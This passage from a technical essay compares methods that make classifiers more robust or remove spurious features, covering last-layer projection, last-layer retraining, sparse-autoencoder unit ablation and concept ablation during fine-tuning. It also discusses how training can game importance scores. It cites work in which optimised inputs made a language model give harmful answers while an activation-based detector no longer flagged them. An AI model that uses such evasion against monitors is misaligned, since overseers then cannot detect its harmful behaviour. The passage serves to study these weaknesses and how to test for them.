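Training on more images seems to improve robustness much more than CIFS does. In Yan and colleagues' AutoAttack test, a larger network called WideResNet-28-10 scored 47.20% with plain adversarial training and 49.75% with CIFS. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) reports 59.53% for a network of the same design that Yair Carmon and colleagues had trained with additional images. That is about 12 points above plain adversarial training, nearly five times the gain from CIFS, but the training recipes and test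 images also differ, so the additional images may not explain the whole gap.

### Changing only the last layer

Singh and colleagues leave the trained network alone except for its final layer. They record the last hidden layer's activations φ on the training images and find the principal directions $u_i$ of those activations. With $\lambda_i$ as the average squared activation along $u_i$, and $\beta_c$ as the trained parameters for class *c*, the robustness score is

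$$s_c(u_i) = \lambda_i\,(\beta_c \cdot u_i)^2.$$

A direction's importance score for a class is its average squared contribution to the class's logit, with a baseline of zero. For each class, the method keeps the *K* highest-scoring directions. It collects all the kept directions in a matrix *U* and replaces β with $UU^\top\beta$, which removes the other directions from every prediction. This needs one forward pass over the training images and no retraining, and the finished network runs as fast as before.

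Contribution scores can help against attacks, as a small example shows. Suppose the activations along one direction have a typical size of 2 and the logit has a sensitivity of 1 to them, so the score is 4. Along another direction, the typical size is 0.1 and the sensitivity is 5, so the score is 0.25. An attacker who can move either activation by 0.5 can move the logit by 0.5 using the first direction, or by 2.5 using the second. Dropping the low-scoring direction typically changes the logit by only 0.5 on clean images, and it removes the more effective of the attacker's two options.

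The projection can make a robust network modestly more robust, but it can't replace robust training. On Carmon and colleagues' network, with *K* = 10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.53% to 60.72% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.09 points. Two competing methods that adapt the input or the model during use lowered accuracy under AutoAttack and took two and eight times as long to run. On a ResNet-18 without adversarial training, the projection raised accuracy under PGD only from 1.0% to 4.4% and lowered clean accuracy by nearly 7 points.

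Some of the PGD comparisons are less reliable. Attacking one network directly left its accuracy at 40%, but images made to fool its projected version lowered the original network's accuracy to 4%. PGD evidently missed the original network's worst cases, and it may have missed the projected network's too.

The projection also does nothing about a spurious feature that contributes a lot, such as water in photographs of ducks, because such a feature scores highly and stays. Retraining the last layer on better data can deal with it. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson showed this in 2022 with Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the bird. They froze the earlier layers and fitted a new last layer on a small set in which backgrounds and birds were balanced:

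$$\min_\beta \sum_{(x,y)} L(\beta \cdot \phi(x),\, y) + \lambda \lVert\beta\rVert_1.$$

The second term pushes unhelpful parameters to zero. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from about 75% to 93%, while average accuracy fell from 98% to 94%. In recognising hair colour in faces, the worst group's accuracy rose from 47% to 88%. The method works only if the last hidden layer already contains the relevant features, and someone has to know the spurious cue to balance the data.

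### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues tested a remedy for cases where no balanced data exists. Their classifier, built on Pythia-70M, had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They used attribution scores to find 67 influential sparse-autoencoder units, looked at what activated each one, judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero.

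Switching off the units raised accuracy on balanced biographies from 62% to 88.5%. Retraining the classifier with the units still off raised it to 93%, as high as a classifier trained on balanced data from the start. Removing random units made no difference. The importance score was used only to select units for a person to inspect, and the person decided which to remove. This was easy to judge because the task involved two professions and a bias that is simple to recognise.

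Helena Casademunt and colleagues extended the idea in 2025 to the fine-tuning of language models. Training a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They identified directions *u* that stood for unwanted concepts and removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot u)\,u,$$

where *u* has length 1. This reduced harmful answers tenfold without hurting performance on the fine-tuning task, and without any change to the training data. The projection blocks a direction outright, so training gets no reward for making a score look lower. The model could still learn the same behaviour through directions that nobody blocked.

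### When the score becomes the target

Penalising a feature's importance score during training can lower the score without changing the network's behaviour. Suppose a glasses detector has a unit *s* that measures skin colour and adds 2*s* to the logit, and a second unit *t* that duplicates *s* but isn't connected to the logit. If the contribution of *s* is penalised, training can change the weight from *s* to the logit to 0 and the weight from *t* to 2. The score for *s* is then zero, but every prediction is the same. Removing *s* and retraining could also shift the weight to *t*.

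The Bayesian-network weights would be an especially poor training target. Alshareef and colleagues cite Madaan and colleagues' work as a reason to study latent features, but their weights measure changes in probability, not in decisions. Training could lower a feature's weight by spreading the feature's values evenly over the intervals, and later layers could undo the change.

Optimisation can be very effective at getting around a measure based on activations, as work on language models shows. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues searched for inputs that made a model give harmful answers while its activations looked harmless to a trained detector. The detector's success rate often fell from 100% to 0%, while the inputs still produced harmful answers 90% of the time. Training has more freedom than this search did, because it adjusts the model itself, which has many more numbers to change than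 the inputs. That freedom has limits, though, because evading the detector also made the model perform worse on a more complex task, writing database queries.

Computing the same score on new images would not reveal that the glasses detector still depends on skin colour, because *s* has a score of zero on every image. The held-out score has to use a new estimate of the concept. For example, an analyst could fit a new direction for skin colour to the trained network's activations, which would also pick up *t*, and ablate it. A more direct, behavioural test is to change only the skin colour in photographs. If this flips as many decisions as it did before training, the penalty has only moved the dependence to another part of the network.

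The behavioural test for adversarial robustness is an attack designed with full knowledge of the defence. CAS's fall from 88.5% to 45.3% shows how much the result can depend on what the attack targets. The controls should include plain adversarial training stopped at its best point, and the same penalty applied to random features that are active about as often as the penalised ones.

Engineers also need to avoid basing their own decisions on the held-out test. If they train 50 versions of a network and keep the one with the lowest flip rate on that test, its measured flip rate will tend to be lower than its true rate. They can instead choose between versions with one set of edited images and save a second set, made with a different generator, for a single test at the end.
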